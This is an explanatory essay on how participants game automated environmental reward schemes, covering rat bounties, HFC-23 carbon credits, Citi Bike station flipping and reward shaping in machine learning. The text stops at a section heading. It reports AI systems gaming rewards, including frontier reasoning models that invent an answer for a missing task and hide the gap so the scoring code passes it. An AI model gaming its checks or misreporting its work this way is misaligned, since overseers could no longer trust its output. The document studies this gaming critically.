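# How people game automated environmental reward schemes, and what AI checking changes

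## How automated environmental rewards work and what counts as gaming them

An automated environmental reward scheme pays people for reducing some harm to the environment, and calculates the payment by applying a set rule to recorded data. Its *participants*, the people, firms or public bodies it rewards, may be factories that destroy a greenhouse gas, households that use less electricity on a hot afternoon, cyclists who earn points for moving shared bikes (as in New York's Citi Bike scheme), or city officials whose promotion depends on air-quality readings. The *operator* is the body that writes the rules and pays the rewards. Operators seldom observe the reduction in harm directly. They base the reward on a recorded number, so a participant who can change the number without reducing the harm still gets the reward.

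Governments paid for environmental results in this way long before they had computers. In 1902 the French administration of Hanoi feared that rats would bring plague from southern China, so it offered a bounty for dead ones. City hall did not want to receive thousands of carcasses, so it asked only for the tails and paid about a penny each. The historian Michael Vann found daily tallies in a French colonial archive that rose from 500 rats on the first day to more than 20,000 at the peak. In Gilbert (2018), *Interview with Michael G. Vann*, he said that after about three months officials learned that live rats without tails were running around outside the city. They then found rat farms in the suburban villages and a black market that brought in rats from all over Tonkin, the north of Vietnam. In a later conversation with Franceschini, *The Great Hanoi Rat Hunt*, Vann explained that people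 cut off the tail, collected the bounty and released the rat so that it could breed.

The better-known companion story, in which people in colonial Delhi bred cobras for a British bounty, has much weaker support. Writers often present the two as equally solid, as *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018) does. But The Week's *Cobra skin and rat tails* (2019) found little historical evidence for the cobra story, and the Friends of Snakes Society, an Indian conservation group, found even less when it searched newspapers and government files. Its article, *How a 19th-Century Colonial Rumour Became an Economics Lesson*, traces the rumour to an allegation about Madras in 1873 and a Bombay government resolution of 1877, which predicted breeding if the reward went up but cited no case of it. When the Bombay government asked naturalists in 1887, they called breeding for the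 reward "highly improbable". The society found no breeding operation or prosecution, and the allegations it found concern Madras, Bombay and Bengal rather than Delhi. It campaigns against the phrase "cobra effect", so it isn't neutral, but it gives dates and file numbers that others can check.

### From purpose to payment

In every such scheme, the operator has a purpose, picks a quantity it can record, estimates a baseline, writes a payment rule, arranges some check on the records, and pays. In Hanoi the purpose was to keep plague out by killing rats, and the recorded quantity was tails. The baseline was an assumption that each tail came from a rat that would otherwise still be alive in the city. The payment rule was a penny a tail, and the only check Vann describes was a count.

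In general, the *baseline* is the estimate of what would have happened without the scheme, and the *payment rule* is the formula or model that turns recorded data into a reward. The simplest version is:

payment = price × (baseline − measured harm)

Suppose a factory would have emitted 1,000 tonnes of a gas this year without a reward scheme, its meter records 700, and the price is €10 a tonne. The scheme pays the factory €10 × (1,000 − 700) = €3,000. The figure from which measured emissions are subtracted, here 1,000, is called the baseline. It has to be estimated, because no instrument can measure what the factory would have emitted. The newest carbon market under the UN climate convention (UNFCCC) therefore has a deliberately cautious rule. Its standard *Setting the baseline in mechanism methodologies*, in force since May 2025, requires a baseline below an already conservative estimate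 of business as usual.

Carbon schemes usually pay in credits. A *credit* is a tradable certificate for one unit of harm avoided, in most cases one tonne of carbon dioxide or its equivalent. The largest scheme of this kind has been the Clean Development Mechanism, which the Kyoto Protocol created in 1997 so that rich countries could count reductions in poorer ones toward their own targets. Calel, Colmer and colleagues (2025), in *Do Carbon Offsets Offset Carbon?*, describe how it treats a wind farm. A national ministry, an accredited outside evaluator and the scheme's executive board each review the developer's design document, and once the turbines run, a third party confirms that they are generating. The site records electricity, but the scheme's purpose is to reduce carbon, so the rule multiplies the megawatt-hours by the average emissions of the power stations on the same grid. This multiplier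 includes the baseline, because it assumes that wind displaces the grid's usual mix of power. At an illustrative 0.9 tonnes per megawatt-hour, 100,000 megawatt-hours would earn 90,000 credits.

In carbon markets, monitoring, reporting and verification (MRV) is the process that leads from measurement to credit. As IAM Consortium's *World bank study* outlines it, a project measures its reduction, reports it to an accredited third party, and receives credits once that party has verified it.

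Schemes vary widely in how much of this chain they automate. In the simplest, a clerk or a spreadsheet applies a fixed formula to figures that participants submit. In others, devices supply the figures. The World Bank (2023) lists smart sensors, satellites, drones and AI among the technologies now entering a process that has relied on manual work and in-person surveys. Verra, which runs a large carbon-crediting programme, is turning its most widely used methods into software. According to *Verra’s First DMRV Solar Project Pushes Carbon Credits into the Digital Era*, a calculation engine works out the reductions for each period and a second tool flags missing or incorrect entries. A check for completeness and consistency will catch a blank field more readily than a plausible false figure. More automated schemes use *AI verifiers*, machine-learning systems that judge whether submitted readings,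 images or documents support a claim. In *AI-administered schemes*, an AI system sets the reward, decides the claim, or both.

The Integrity Council for the Voluntary Carbon Market (ICVCM), which sets quality criteria for carbon credits, surveyed people in the trade about digital MRV in the winter of 2025–26. ICVCM's *Digital MRV and Carbon Credit Integrity* (2026) reports 137 responses. Of the respondents, 72% use geospatial tools and 69% use remote sensing, mostly for forests. The most common worry, named by 58%, was data integrity and quality, meaning whether records are accurate and whether anyone has tampered with them. Only 15% named earlier detection of fraud or other risks as a benefit, although two-fifths supply infrastructure such as data services or digital MRV and so have some reason to praise it. Most respondents (74%) found it unclear who is responsible for what, especially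 when a model or its data turn out to be wrong.

### What specification gaming means

*Specification gaming*, a term from AI research, means meeting the letter of a rule that sets a reward while defeating the rule's purpose. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) at the AI laboratory DeepMind collected around 60 examples in their post *Specification gaming*. In one, researchers wanted a robotic arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's underside. The system learned to flip the red block over instead. The fault lay in the reward, since the learning algorithm had worked as intended. The post also gives the human example of a student who gets marks for correct homework and copies a classmate's answers.

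The idea carries over to people because a payment rule is a kind of contract, and economists have long held that nobody can write a complete one. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) lists the causes: drafters cannot foresee every circumstance, foresight and drafting cost money, and some important facts cannot be proved to whoever enforces the deal. A buyer who orders 100 pounds of peas does not specify that they should not be rotten, just as a bounty on rat tails does not require the rat to be dead. The paper also points to a difference, which is bad for operators. An AI system starts, at least in principle, with the goal its designer gives it, whereas people already have goals of their own. The Lego system found its trick by trial and error in training, while a factory manager can search the rulebook for one.

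Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure stops being a good measure once somebody makes it a target. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises a taxonomy in which specification gaming by participants is the adversarial variety, where people deliberately manipulate the measure. A measure can also fail when nobody games it, for instance because it tracks the goal only within the normal range.

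In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) define gaming as an action that scores highly but that developers or users did not intend. They tested models in eight settings, and every frontier model tested gamed the specification at least some of the time in most of them. In one setting, which resembles a claims office, the model must complete a batch of tasks, but the file that should describe one of them is empty. The model knows that the scoring code checks only whether each answer exists and has the right format. If it invents an answer and does not mention the missing description, it has gamed the specification. It has also produced a false record, which raises the question of where gaming ends and fraud begins.

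### Fraud, lack of additionality and honest error

Fraud, which means getting money by deception, partly overlaps with gaming. *Spoofing*, which means making a device or data feed report something that did not happen, is an example of both. Payment depends only on the recorded figure, so the spoofer meets the payment rule while defeating its purpose and committing fraud.

Much gaming involves no lie. In another of the settings that Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues built, a customer-service model can raise its ratings by sending the rating link to friendly customers and not to angry ones. A human employee who did this would break no law, and a household that ran its air conditioner harder on the days the utility uses to calculate its baseline ordinarily wouldn't either. Fraud can also occur without gaming. Friends of Snakes Society mentions officials in colonial wildlife bounty schemes who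 paid out inflated claims. They bypassed the payment rule instead of meeting it, because they paid out more than the tally supported.

The Hanoi tail is a borderline case. The rule required a tail and the seller handed over a real one, but lawyers could argue over whether that amounts to claiming the rat is dead. The distinction hardly matters to the operator, since the rat is alive either way.

A reduction has *additionality* if it would not have happened without the reward. ICVCM's *The Core Carbon Principles* requires this of every credit. Rewarding reductions that lack it wastes money even when nobody games the scheme, and Indian wind power is the best-measured example. Calel and colleagues compared each wind farm that received credits with farms built without them in the same state and year. If the credited farm was bigger, windier and closer to a grid connection, it must have looked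 more profitable, and its developer would very likely have built it anyway. At Jangi in Gujarat, for instance, a 91.8-megawatt farm completed in 2011 received credits. Ten miles away, another developer finished a 7.5-megawatt farm that same year without credits, despite poorer wind and a longer line to the substation. Of 476 registered farms, 257 failed this test, and they held 52% of the credits approved for Indian wind. That share is a lower bound because the method catches only blatant cases.

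A developer who would have built anyway, but who files true figures and wins approval, has not gamed the scheme, though the reviewers have misjudged the project. But the scheme's test for additionality depends on a forecast. The project's rate of return has to clear a benchmark with credit revenue and miss it without, and a developer can nudge the forecast down until the return without credits falls below the benchmark. Such cases are borderline, and outsiders can rarely tell whether a project was gamed, because the authorities cannot verify the numbers. Calel and colleagues mention manipulated applications as one possible cause of what they found, but they put more weight on institutions. Indian authorities favoured large projects in good locations, and the board had little capacity to vet the projects submitted to it. The 52% therefore measures waste and should not be quoted as a rate of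 gaming.

Honest error is not gaming. A drifting sensor, for example, may overstate a reduction one year and understate it the next. Errors are more suspicious when they all favor a larger payment, but even that does not prove intent, because participants choose whether to join. VoxDev's *Paying to pollute* (2025) describes Chinese manufacturers in the Clean Development Mechanism that had forecast a 20% fall in their emissions, which instead rose by 49% over four years. Chen, Ryan and Xu, the economists who did the study, attribute 70% of the rise to selection, since fast-growing firms were more likely to take part, and the rest to efficient new equipment that let firms expand. A firm that deliberately left expected growth out of its forecast gamed the rule, but a firm surprised by its own growth could have submitted an identical application by mistake. This is one argument for baselines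 that participants do not write themselves, and the UNFCCC standard encourages common baselines partly to avoid such selection bias.

### Four routes to an unearned payment

The factory in the example above can earn another €1,000 honestly by cutting another 100 tonnes. It can also get that money in four other ways.

1. **Produce the harm.** If the scheme pays for gas destroyed, the factory makes 100 extra tonnes and destroys them. The baseline rises to 1,100 and the meter still shows 700. The rat farmers did this, and so did refrigerant factories that ran overtime to make more of the by-product HFC-23.
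2. **Raise the baseline.** The factory emits 700 tonnes as before and persuades the operator that it would have emitted 1,100. It might do so with a generous forecast, a well-chosen reference year, or heavier use during the period that sets the baseline.
3. **Falsify the reading.** The chimney emits 700 tonnes and the meter reports 600.
4. **Forge the evidence or win over the checker.** The factory leaves the meter alone and submits invented documents or photographs, or it picks, pays or misleads whoever approves the claim. The checker may be an auditor or an AI verifier.

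Hatching wild snake eggs to claim a reward is a borderline case of producing the harm. The naturalist who answered the Bombay government in 1887 thought that the breeding rumours came from people who collected wild eggs and kept them until they hatched, so that they could claim the reward on any venomous young. He wanted the practice encouraged. That seems right, because these people had not increased the number of snakes.

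Participants are more tempted to take any of these routes when the *manipulation cost* is low. This is the cost of shifting the recorded figure by one unit without changing the real outcome. Suppose a real cut costs the factory €6 a tonne and a fictitious one costs €2, including the risk of a penalty. At a price of €10, the factory makes €4 on each real tonne and €8 on each fictitious one. It can sell both, so making real cuts cheap doesn't prevent fictitious ones. Raising the price doesn't help either, because it increases the profit on both equally. Checks help to the extent that they raise the €2 cost of a fictitious tonne. An AI verifier can be judged by the same figure, which it may raise, or may lower if participants learn what it accepts.

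The right fix depends on how people game the scheme. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) sorts cases of AI systems gaming their rewards into two overlapping groups: those where the reward itself is flawed, so designers generally have to change what they reward, and those where the surroundings leave a gap, such as a bug, that designers have to close. False readings and forged evidence mostly require closing gaps, with better-protected devices and better checkers. When people produce the harm or raise the baseline, the scheme usually needs a different payment rule, because the data can be entirely true. Even a flawless AI verifier in Hanoi would have paid for the tails of farmed rats, because the tails were genuine.

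## Checking whether the reward makes the harm worth producing

Before choosing meters or auditors for a scheme, its designers can compare the reward for removing one unit of harm with what it costs a participant to produce and remove that unit. If the reward is larger, participants can profit by producing harm in order to remove it, without falsifying any readings.

Usually the harm is a by-product of something that sells, so the sale covers part of the cost. For each tonne of the product, making more of it pays when:

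reward for the by-product removed + sale price of the product > cost of making the product + cost of removing the by-product

A designer can run this check in two ways. Setting the sale price to zero shows whether participants could afford to make the product and throw it away. Using the real price shows whether the reward makes an unprofitable tonne profitable. Failures at the real price are harder to notice because the factory sells its product and looks like any other.

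### The calculation for HFC-23

HCFC-22 is a refrigerant for air conditioners and a raw material for polymers such as Teflon. Making it also creates HFC-23, a waste gas with almost no commercial use. UNFCCC's *Implications of the establishment of new hydrochlorofluorocarbon-22 (HCFC-22) facilities* (2011) notes that plants in developing countries commonly vented the gas, since destroying it cost money and earned nothing. The Clean Development Mechanism then gave plants credits for burning it, counting one tonne of HFC-23 as 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide.

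At a waste rate of 3%, making a tonne of refrigerant also produces 30 kilograms of HFC-23. Burning those 30 kilograms earns 0.03 × 11,700 = 351 credits, or €3,510 at an illustrative €10 a credit. The prices and costs below come from Carbon Market Watch's *Ethically Bankrupt*, a 2010 paper that the Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a campaign group, wrote against the projects. It gives a Chinese refrigerant price of €813 a tonne in 2009 and a record €1,626 in 2010. Raw materials for a tonne cost about €1,026 in 2010. Destroying the waste gas cost €0.17 per tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent, or about €60 for the 30 kilograms. UNFCCC's range is somewhat higher, at $0.20 to $0.50, but the difference hardly affects the result.

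So a plant could have vented the refrigerant, burned the waste gas and still had about €2,400 a tonne left to cover wages, energy and profit. The UNFCCC mentions venting as a possibility, not as a known practice.

Real plants earned less than this. China taxed the credit revenue at 65%, and the World Bank had contracted to buy credits from two Chinese plants at about €6 each. On those terms, credits brought in roughly €680 per tonne of refrigerant after tax and destruction costs, which is less than the raw materials cost. A Chinese plant would therefore have lost money by making refrigerant just to throw it away. But at the 2010 refrigerant price, it earned about €600 a tonne after paying for materials, or €1,280 with credits. If the price had dropped to €900, the plant would have lost €126 a tonne without credits and gained about €550 with them, so the credits gave it good reason to keep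 running in a weak market.

Plants could also produce more waste gas while making the same amount of refrigerant, which was much cheaper. The waste rate depends partly on how operators run the process. Raising it by one percentage point earns another 117 credits per tonne of refrigerant, worth €1,170 at €10 each. Destroying the extra gas costs about €20, and the plant also loses some fluorine.

The scheme's designers knew about both incentives and wrote two caps into the crediting method, AM0001. A plant could earn credits only on refrigerant output up to its highest annual level in a reference period between 2000 and 2004. The credited waste rate could not exceed 3% or the plant's own lowest annual rate in that period, whichever was lower. Newly built plants could not take part. The caps limited a plant's total gain, but below them each extra tonne was as profitable as before.

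### What the plants did

*Perverse incentives under the CDM* (Schneider, 2011) used data from the registered projects to compare periods when plants could earn credits with periods when they could not. The plants produced significantly less HFC-23 when it earned them no credits, and the CDM's rules appeared to be the main factor in how much refrigerant they made.

A year earlier, the campaign group Carbon Market Watch, then called CDM Watch, had presented the same kind of evidence plant by plant. Its formal request to change the method, *Revision to AM0001 to address methodological issues* (2010), covers 19 projects and 163 monitoring reports. Most plants' waste rates varied considerably between 2000 and 2004. Once crediting began, eleven plants stayed at or just above the highest rate that earned credits. Another plant started below its threshold, then exceeded it in every later report.

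Two plants, one in China and one in Mexico, used up their annual allowance of refrigerant early and then went a whole monitoring period without credits, during which both ran at much lower waste rates. The Chinese plant, Changshu Haike, averaged 1.1% over five months, compared with 1.64% in its best year before the scheme. Waste rates can change with a plant's load and the age of its catalyst, but UNFCCC's *Note on AM0001*, by the expert panel that advises the CDM's board on methods, records that the plant's output was in its typical range at the time. Two plants are a small sample, but both had the equipment and skill to make less waste, and did so when it no longer earned credits.

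Refrigerant output followed the rules just as closely. The panel counted twelve plants that stopped production when they reached the cap, two that stayed below it and six that went past it. One Chinese plant made a steady 15 to 20 tonnes a day until it reached the eligible amount. It then cut production, shut down in April 2008, and started again on 1 May, the first day of its new crediting year. Refrigerant was apparently not worth making for a plant like this without credits. The six plants that went past the cap must have found it worthwhile, so their output is weaker evidence of gaming.

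The waste-rate cap also led some managers to cut waste, an effect critics seldom mention. At another Chinese plant, Changshu 3F, the rate had been above 2.88% in each of the three years before the scheme, and 2.88% became its cap. According to its application, the plant would destroy more gas than it could claim for. Instead, it brought the rate down to 2.90% in 2007 and 2.89% in the years after. Waste above the cap earned nothing and used up fluorine, so the managers cut the rate almost to the cap and no further.

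A plant could report its gas accurately and still receive some credits it hadn't earned. Its flow meter could measure the HFC-23 correctly and its incinerator could destroy more than 99.9% of it, but the plant would not have made some of that gas without the scheme.

### The case for the projects

Szabo's *W.Bank defends controversial HFC carbon-cut plants* reports that the World Bank, which had put money into two of the Chinese plants, defended them in August 2010. The Bank called CDM Watch's analysis "narrow and simplistic" because it left out operating conditions and technical capacity. It attributed the growth in refrigerant production to economic development, since China made far more HCFC-22 than the credited plants did. It also warned that developing countries had no other source of money for destroying the gas.

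According to UNFCCC figures, developing countries' use of HCFC-22 did rise, from about 117,000 tonnes in 2000 to 558,000 in 2009. That makes it implausible that plants produced most of the refrigerant just to get credits. But rising demand doesn't explain why a plant would close in April and reopen on 1 May, and it has no bearing on the waste rate. Credited plants may also have taken sales from newer ones. The UN panel thought newer plants probably wasted less, while the Bank maintained that plants outside the scheme were less efficient. The Bank's figure for those plants, 3.7%, came from subtracting reported emissions from atmospheric estimates. According to the EIA's rebuttal, that research's lead author said several errors could change the figure dramatically.

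The Bank also claimed that credits never brought in more than the refrigerant. That depended on prices. UNFCCC calculated that at $10 a credit, credit revenue was three times refrigerant revenue if the refrigerant sold for $1 a kilogram, and three-quarters of it at $4. The Bank was hardly neutral, since it had contracted to buy nearly 130 million credits for €775 million. The campaigners also had a cause to promote, but anyone could check their plant data against the monitoring reports.

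Economists later offered a more serious defence by comparing the unearned credits with reductions that earned none. The caps stayed fixed while the industry grew, so a plant might destroy more gas than it could claim for. In *The Net Emissions Impact of HFC-23 Offset Projects*, Munnings, Leard and Bento (2016) studied 12 projects in China and Mexico between 2006 and 2013. They projected each plant's emissions without the scheme and compared them with the level the scheme had assigned. If the assigned level was higher than the projection, credits for the difference were unearned; if it was lower, the plant had made cuts that earned no credits.

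In the case they consider closest to reality, their middle projection gives about 5,900 tonnes of HFC-23 credited without a real reduction and about 5,900 tonnes reduced without credit, so on balance the atmosphere was no worse off. But the result depends heavily on the projection. Under the low-growth projection, the projects increased net emissions by about 8,000 tonnes of HFC-23, and under the high-growth one, the projects reduced net emissions by 34,000 tonnes. The middle projection assumes that emissions at each plant grow by 4.6% a year, a rate one industry expert suggested, until 2008 and then stay level. It also starts from what each plant emitted in 2002, so it makes little allowance for plants that could have cut their waste rate as Changshu Haike did.

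The plants also burned a good deal of gas that they would otherwise have vented, so the campaign group EIA UK (2026) goes too far when it writes that the firms made vast profits "without real emission cuts".

### Russia, where the caps came off

Joint Implementation, the Kyoto Protocol's sister scheme for countries with their own emission targets, is a cleaner test. Two Russian chemical plants earned credits for destroying HFC-23 and sulphur hexafluoride (SF6), an even stronger greenhouse gas used in electrical equipment. Two of their three projects began under the CDM's caps. *Has JI reduced GHG emissions?* (2015) reports that those two projects dropped the caps in June 2011 and backdated the change to January 2010. Waste generation jumped to unprecedented levels from the second quarter of 2011, mostly because the plants produced more waste per unit of output, not because output rose.

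Lambert Schneider and Anja Kollmuss estimated from the plants' data that 28 to 33 million credits were unearned, or 66–79% of those issued while no caps applied. Scientific American's *Carbon-Credits Scheme Linked to Increased Production of Greenhouse Gases* reports that at one plant, HaloPolymer Perm, waste SF6 reached 16.9% of useful SF6, up from 2% before the plant could earn credits. At SF6's warming factor of 23,900, the extra waste was worth about 3,560 credits per tonne of useful gas.

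The timing makes demand an unlikely explanation. But the Russian records are less trustworthy than the Chinese ones. In some periods the plants reported burning more HFC-23 than they had generated, which is impossible, and the auditor did not object. Some of the excess may therefore have been reported but never produced.

### Repairing the rule

In August 2010 the CDM's board held back credits from six plants, according to Inside Climate News' *World Bank Caught in Controversy Over Suspect Carbon Credits*. The board later suspended the method for new projects and renewals, and then debated a lower cap on the waste rate. CDM Watch (2011) describes a choice between 1% and 1.4%, and UNFCCC's *Request to the Meth Panel related to the draft revised methodology AM0001* describes a later choice between 1% and 1.2%. The board settled on 1%, although CDM Watch had asked for 0.2%.

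The calculation from the start of this section shows how much the choice mattered. The last column assumes €10 a credit, no tax, and €60 to destroy the waste from a plant running at 3%.

| Credited waste rate | Credits per tonne of refrigerant | Credit revenue after destruction |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 351 | €3,450 |
| 1.4% | 164 | €1,578 |
| 1% | 117 | €1,110 |
| 0.2% | 23 | €174 |

At 1%, plants had little reason to raise their waste rate, because few could run below that level. But €1,110 still exceeded the €1,026 cost of raw materials, so plants still had a reason to make extra refrigerant. At 0.2%, the credits would have covered little more than the cost of destruction.

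Calel (2011), in a comment also titled *Perverse incentives under the CDM*, argued that a better benchmark would not solve the problem. Calel described a game in which the developer decides whether to produce the gas, and the board then decides whether to issue credits for destroying it. Once the gas exists, the plant will vent it if the board refuses credits, so a board that cares about the climate will issue them. The developer knows this and produces the gas. Repeating the game doesn't help, since the developer does best by producing every time. Calel concluded that the board must be able to commit itself to refusing credits, or else a multilateral fund should pay for destruction directly.

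In Calel's game the board can only pay in full or not at all. With HFC-23 it could also have paid in part, because destroying the gas was so cheap that a small fraction of the credits would have covered the cost. A low benchmark could therefore have worked, provided the board was willing to impose one. On the board's willingness, events support Calel. According to critics in PR Newswire's *Massive climate subsidies to super greenhouse gas industry to continue*, the new cap did not apply to crediting periods already under way. HFC-23 projects had received 277 million credits by April 2011 and about 540 million by July 2015.

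Buyers refused HFC-23 credits more firmly. The European Union stopped accepting them in its carbon market in May 2013, a few months after New Zealand did.

The bans did not settle who would pay to burn the gas, a problem the World Bank had warned about. Munnings and colleagues cite a forecast that the credited plants would emit about 112 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent a year if they stopped destroying the gas. They add that China seemed willing to subsidise destruction at plants already in the CDM, but had not offered this to other plants.

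## Checking whether doing, undoing and redoing the work pays

A second design test is to add up what the scheme pays for any series of actions that leaves the world as it began. Unlike comparing the reward with the cost of producing the harm, this test doesn't require an estimate of that cost. If the total is above zero, participants can repeat the series for as long as the operator keeps paying. A scheme that pays plants to burn HFC-23 but charges them nothing for making it fails the test, because a plant can make extra HFC-23 and then be paid to burn it.

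The clearest example is Citi Bike, the New York bike-sharing system run by the ride-hailing company Lyft. The harm here is a shortage, not pollution, since a rider may find no bike near home or no free dock near the office. Lyft employs people to truck bikes from full stations to empty ones, and since 2016 riders called Bike Angels have also earned rewards for riding them there. Freund, Henderson and colleagues (2019), who helped design the programme and so had a stake in its success, report in *Analytics and Bikes* that the Angels improved service about as much as conventional rebalancing did, for far less money and with far less environmental harm.

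### How riders earned $4.80 for one block

The New York Times reporter Christopher Maag (2024), in *The Hustlers Who Make $6,000 a Month by Gaming Citi Bikes*, explained how the points added up. Taking a bike from a completely full station earned up to four points, and leaving it at an empty one earned up to four more. Anyone who moved at least four bikes within 24 hours had all their points tripled. Lyft paid 20 cents a point, so the most a rider could earn was:

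(4 + 4) × 3 = 24 points, and 24 × $0.20 = $4.80 a ride

The algorithm recalculated each station's points every 15 minutes, and the offers stayed the same in between, however many bikes had moved. The programme had set points from historical usage until the summer of 2017, when it switched to current conditions. At that time it re-evaluated conditions every 30 minutes, according to Newswise's *Need a ride*. The change let Lyft reward riders for relieving shortages as they arose, but riders could also create a shortage and within minutes be offered points for relieving it.

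At 10 a.m. on a Tuesday in August 2024, seven Angels met at the station on Broadway and 53rd Street. Each rode a bike one block east to Seventh Avenue, docked it, ran back and took another. By 10:14 the Broadway station was empty and the Seventh Avenue one was full. At 10:15 the algorithm reset and offered the maximum, $4.80, for every bike returned to Broadway. The men then rode the bikes back to Broadway, running to Seventh Avenue after each trip to get another. Once they had refilled Broadway, the algorithm could reward eastward trips again at the next reset.

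Riders called this "station flipping". It was specification gaming, even though the docks reported every bike's location accurately. Mark Epperson, an actor who took part, told Maag that it was "not really in the spirit of the program". Another rider asked how it could be cheating when Lyft was free to change the algorithm.

Estimates of the earnings come mostly from the riders. Maag's figure of $6,000 a month assumed ideal conditions and would take 1,250 rides at the maximum rate. Epperson told FOX 5 NY, in *Lyft cracking down on Citi Bike riders cashing in big*, that he had made $1,000 to $2,000 a month over the summer, and that some others, who did nothing else, made $7,000 to $8,000. But high earnings don't prove that a rider flipped stations. The top Angel, known only by the username NS143, collected 19,394 points, worth about $3,800, in the first 18 days of September 2024, and nothing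 in Maag's account suggests that this rider was flipping.

Lyft told Maag that fewer than 10 of its tens of thousands of Angels had flipped stations. Epperson described a group of 10 to 15 besides himself, which is still a tiny minority. The damage was probably small too. Other riders complained about stations left artificially empty or full, but during a flip there was a full station a block from the empty one, so most people who wanted a bike faced a short walk. Brent Mittelstadt, an Oxford philosopher who studies the ethics of algorithms, sided with the flippers because they had won back some control from a company that gave them no employee benefits. His argument is about who deserves the money, but Lyft was still paying for work that left the bikes where they had started.

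### What Lyft changed

In late August 2024, Lyft emailed the flippers and threatened to remove them from the programme. A few days later, six of them were back at the Broadway station but riding longer routes. The flipping soon resumed. At 10 a.m. one Wednesday in September, there were 77 bikes at Broadway. By 10:04 there were 22 fewer, and 31 had appeared on Seventh Avenue. The docks at both stations kept filling and emptying for three hours.

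That November Lyft wrote a version of the round-trip test into its contract with riders. Lyft's *Bike Angels Terms & Conditions* (2024) forbid moving bikes between stations, alone or with others, in a way that raises the points on offer. They also forbid "chained" rides, where each ride starts where the last one ended, if the chain earns more than a single ride with the same net effect. Lyft may cap earnings, deduct points or close accounts.

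It also changed the algorithm and the rewards, according to *My Grueling Quest To Buy A Switch 2 By Riding Citi Bikes*, which the journalist Chris Person published in early 2026 after spending seven months collecting points. A station's score now depends on how many bikes it has usually held as well as how many are there. Gift cards replaced cash, and the value of 1,000 points fell from $200 to $150. Citi Bike's *Rewards* page still advertised gift cards of up to $200 in December 2025, but Person received $450 for 3,000 points. The 25% cut made flipping less profitable, but it also applied to honest riders.

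The scheme was still running in July 2026, when *I Tried to Dethrone New York City's Greatest Citi Bike Angel* (Van Pelt, 2026) described a month spent competing with NS143. Van Pelt rode for 15 hours on the first day and finished more than 100 points behind. Van Pelt lost most of the time walking back for the next bike, and so began steering a second bike alongside the first, which the article strongly advises against.

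Even very short trips can earn money for work that Lyft wants done. Person looked for two stations a block apart, one with too many bikes and the other with too few, and typically earned six points, or 90 cents, for each ride between them. Person walked back after each ride, so the bikes stayed where they were needed.

The payment rule still fails the test, although Person considers the flipping problem solved. Citi Bike's help page, as of May 2026, says that scores update every 15 minutes and that rides that worsen a shortage earn no points, but it mentions no charge for those rides. Any protection against flipping now comes from the scores' dependence on past data and the threat of expulsion.

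### The simulated cyclist that rode in circles

Machine learning researchers had found the same fault a quarter of a century earlier, also with a bicycle. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and learns to do whatever earns it the most reward. If the only reward comes at the end of a long task, the program may never find it. Researchers therefore often add smaller rewards along the way, a practice called *reward shaping*.

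In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) tried to train a program to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. They rewarded it for driving towards the goal but did not penalise it for driving away. It learned to ride in circles of 20 to 50 metres in radius near the starting point, earning a reward on the part of each lap that led towards the goal.

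*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) gives a small worked example. A cyclist stands on a line of four positions, with the goal beyond the last. Every step loses 1 point and reaching the goal earns 100. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 points for each step forward. A step forward now earns 2 points and a step back loses 1, so going forward and back earns 1 point. With unlimited time, the cyclist scores more by going back and forth than by finishing.

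The designer can fix this by subtracting 3 points for each step back. A round trip then loses 2 points, as it did before the designer added anything, while steps forward still earn an immediate reward.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that this works in general. Give every state of the world, s, a fixed score Φ(s), which they call its potential. When an action moves the world from state s to state s′, add to the ordinary reward:

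γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. This addition does not change which behaviours are best.

The proof is easiest to follow with γ = 1, where later rewards aren't discounted. Suppose the world passes through states A, B and C. The added rewards are Φ(B) − Φ(A) and then Φ(C) − Φ(B). Their sum is Φ(C) − Φ(A), because the Φ(B) terms cancel. On a longer path, the terms for all the states in between cancel the same way, so the total depends only on the first and last states and is zero if they are the same.

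With γ below 1, the middle terms still cancel because the discount on each step's reward matches the γ in the formula. As a path grows longer, its final term shrinks towards zero, and the total approaches −Φ(A). That amount is the same for every course of action the program can take from A, so their ranking doesn't change.

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Unless the designer knows more about the task, any other form of added reward, apart from rescaling the original one, can make the wrong behaviour best. This is again because the agent can repeat a loop to keep collecting the added reward. *Shaping* (Parr, 2024) gives the example of a soccer robot that is rewarded for reaching the ball. It can end up vibrating against the ball, touching it over and over, and never try to score.

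An operator pays people to change what they do, so it can't apply the whole theorem. It needs only the cancellation. If commuters drain a station and an Angel refills it, the Angel still gets paid, since the commuters' rides lowered the score and the Angel's rides raised it. An Angel who both drains and refills the station gets nothing, because the two changes cancel.

### The same formula with two bike stations

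Citi Bike's designers already had a natural candidate for Φ. For each station, Freund and colleagues estimate how many people will fail to rent or return a bike over the coming hours, given the number of bikes there now. Φ could be the negative of the sum of these estimates across all stations, which rises as service improves.

Two neighbouring stations have 20 docks each and 20 bikes between them. For illustration, we can assume that the expected number of failures is (n − 10)²/10, where n is the number of bikes at the first station. With ten bikes at each station, we expect no failures and Φ is 0. With all 20 bikes at one station, we expect ten failures and Φ is −10. The operator pays $1 for each failure avoided, and the example covers few enough hours that γ can be 1. A team moves ten bikes from the first station to the second and then brings them back.

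| Move | Change in Φ | Payment if the operator charges for harm | Payment if it rewards only improvements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten bikes out | −10 | −$10 | $0 |
| Ten bikes back | +10 | +$10 | +$10 |
| Round trip | 0 | $0 | +$10 |

Under the formula, the team pays exactly as much for undoing the work as it earns for redoing it. If the operator never charges for undoing the work, the team makes $10 by undoing and redoing it, with no net improvement.

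The 15-minute freeze makes this worse. The first bike back avoids 1.9 failures and the tenth only 0.1, but if the offer stays fixed, all ten earn $1.90 and the return pays $19. Tripling the points raises that payment to $57. Charging for the outward trip would fix this only if the price also changed with every bike. At frozen prices, each outward bike would cost 10 cents, the price when the stations were balanced, so the team would pay $1 and then collect $19, even without the multiplier.

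### Why operators don't charge

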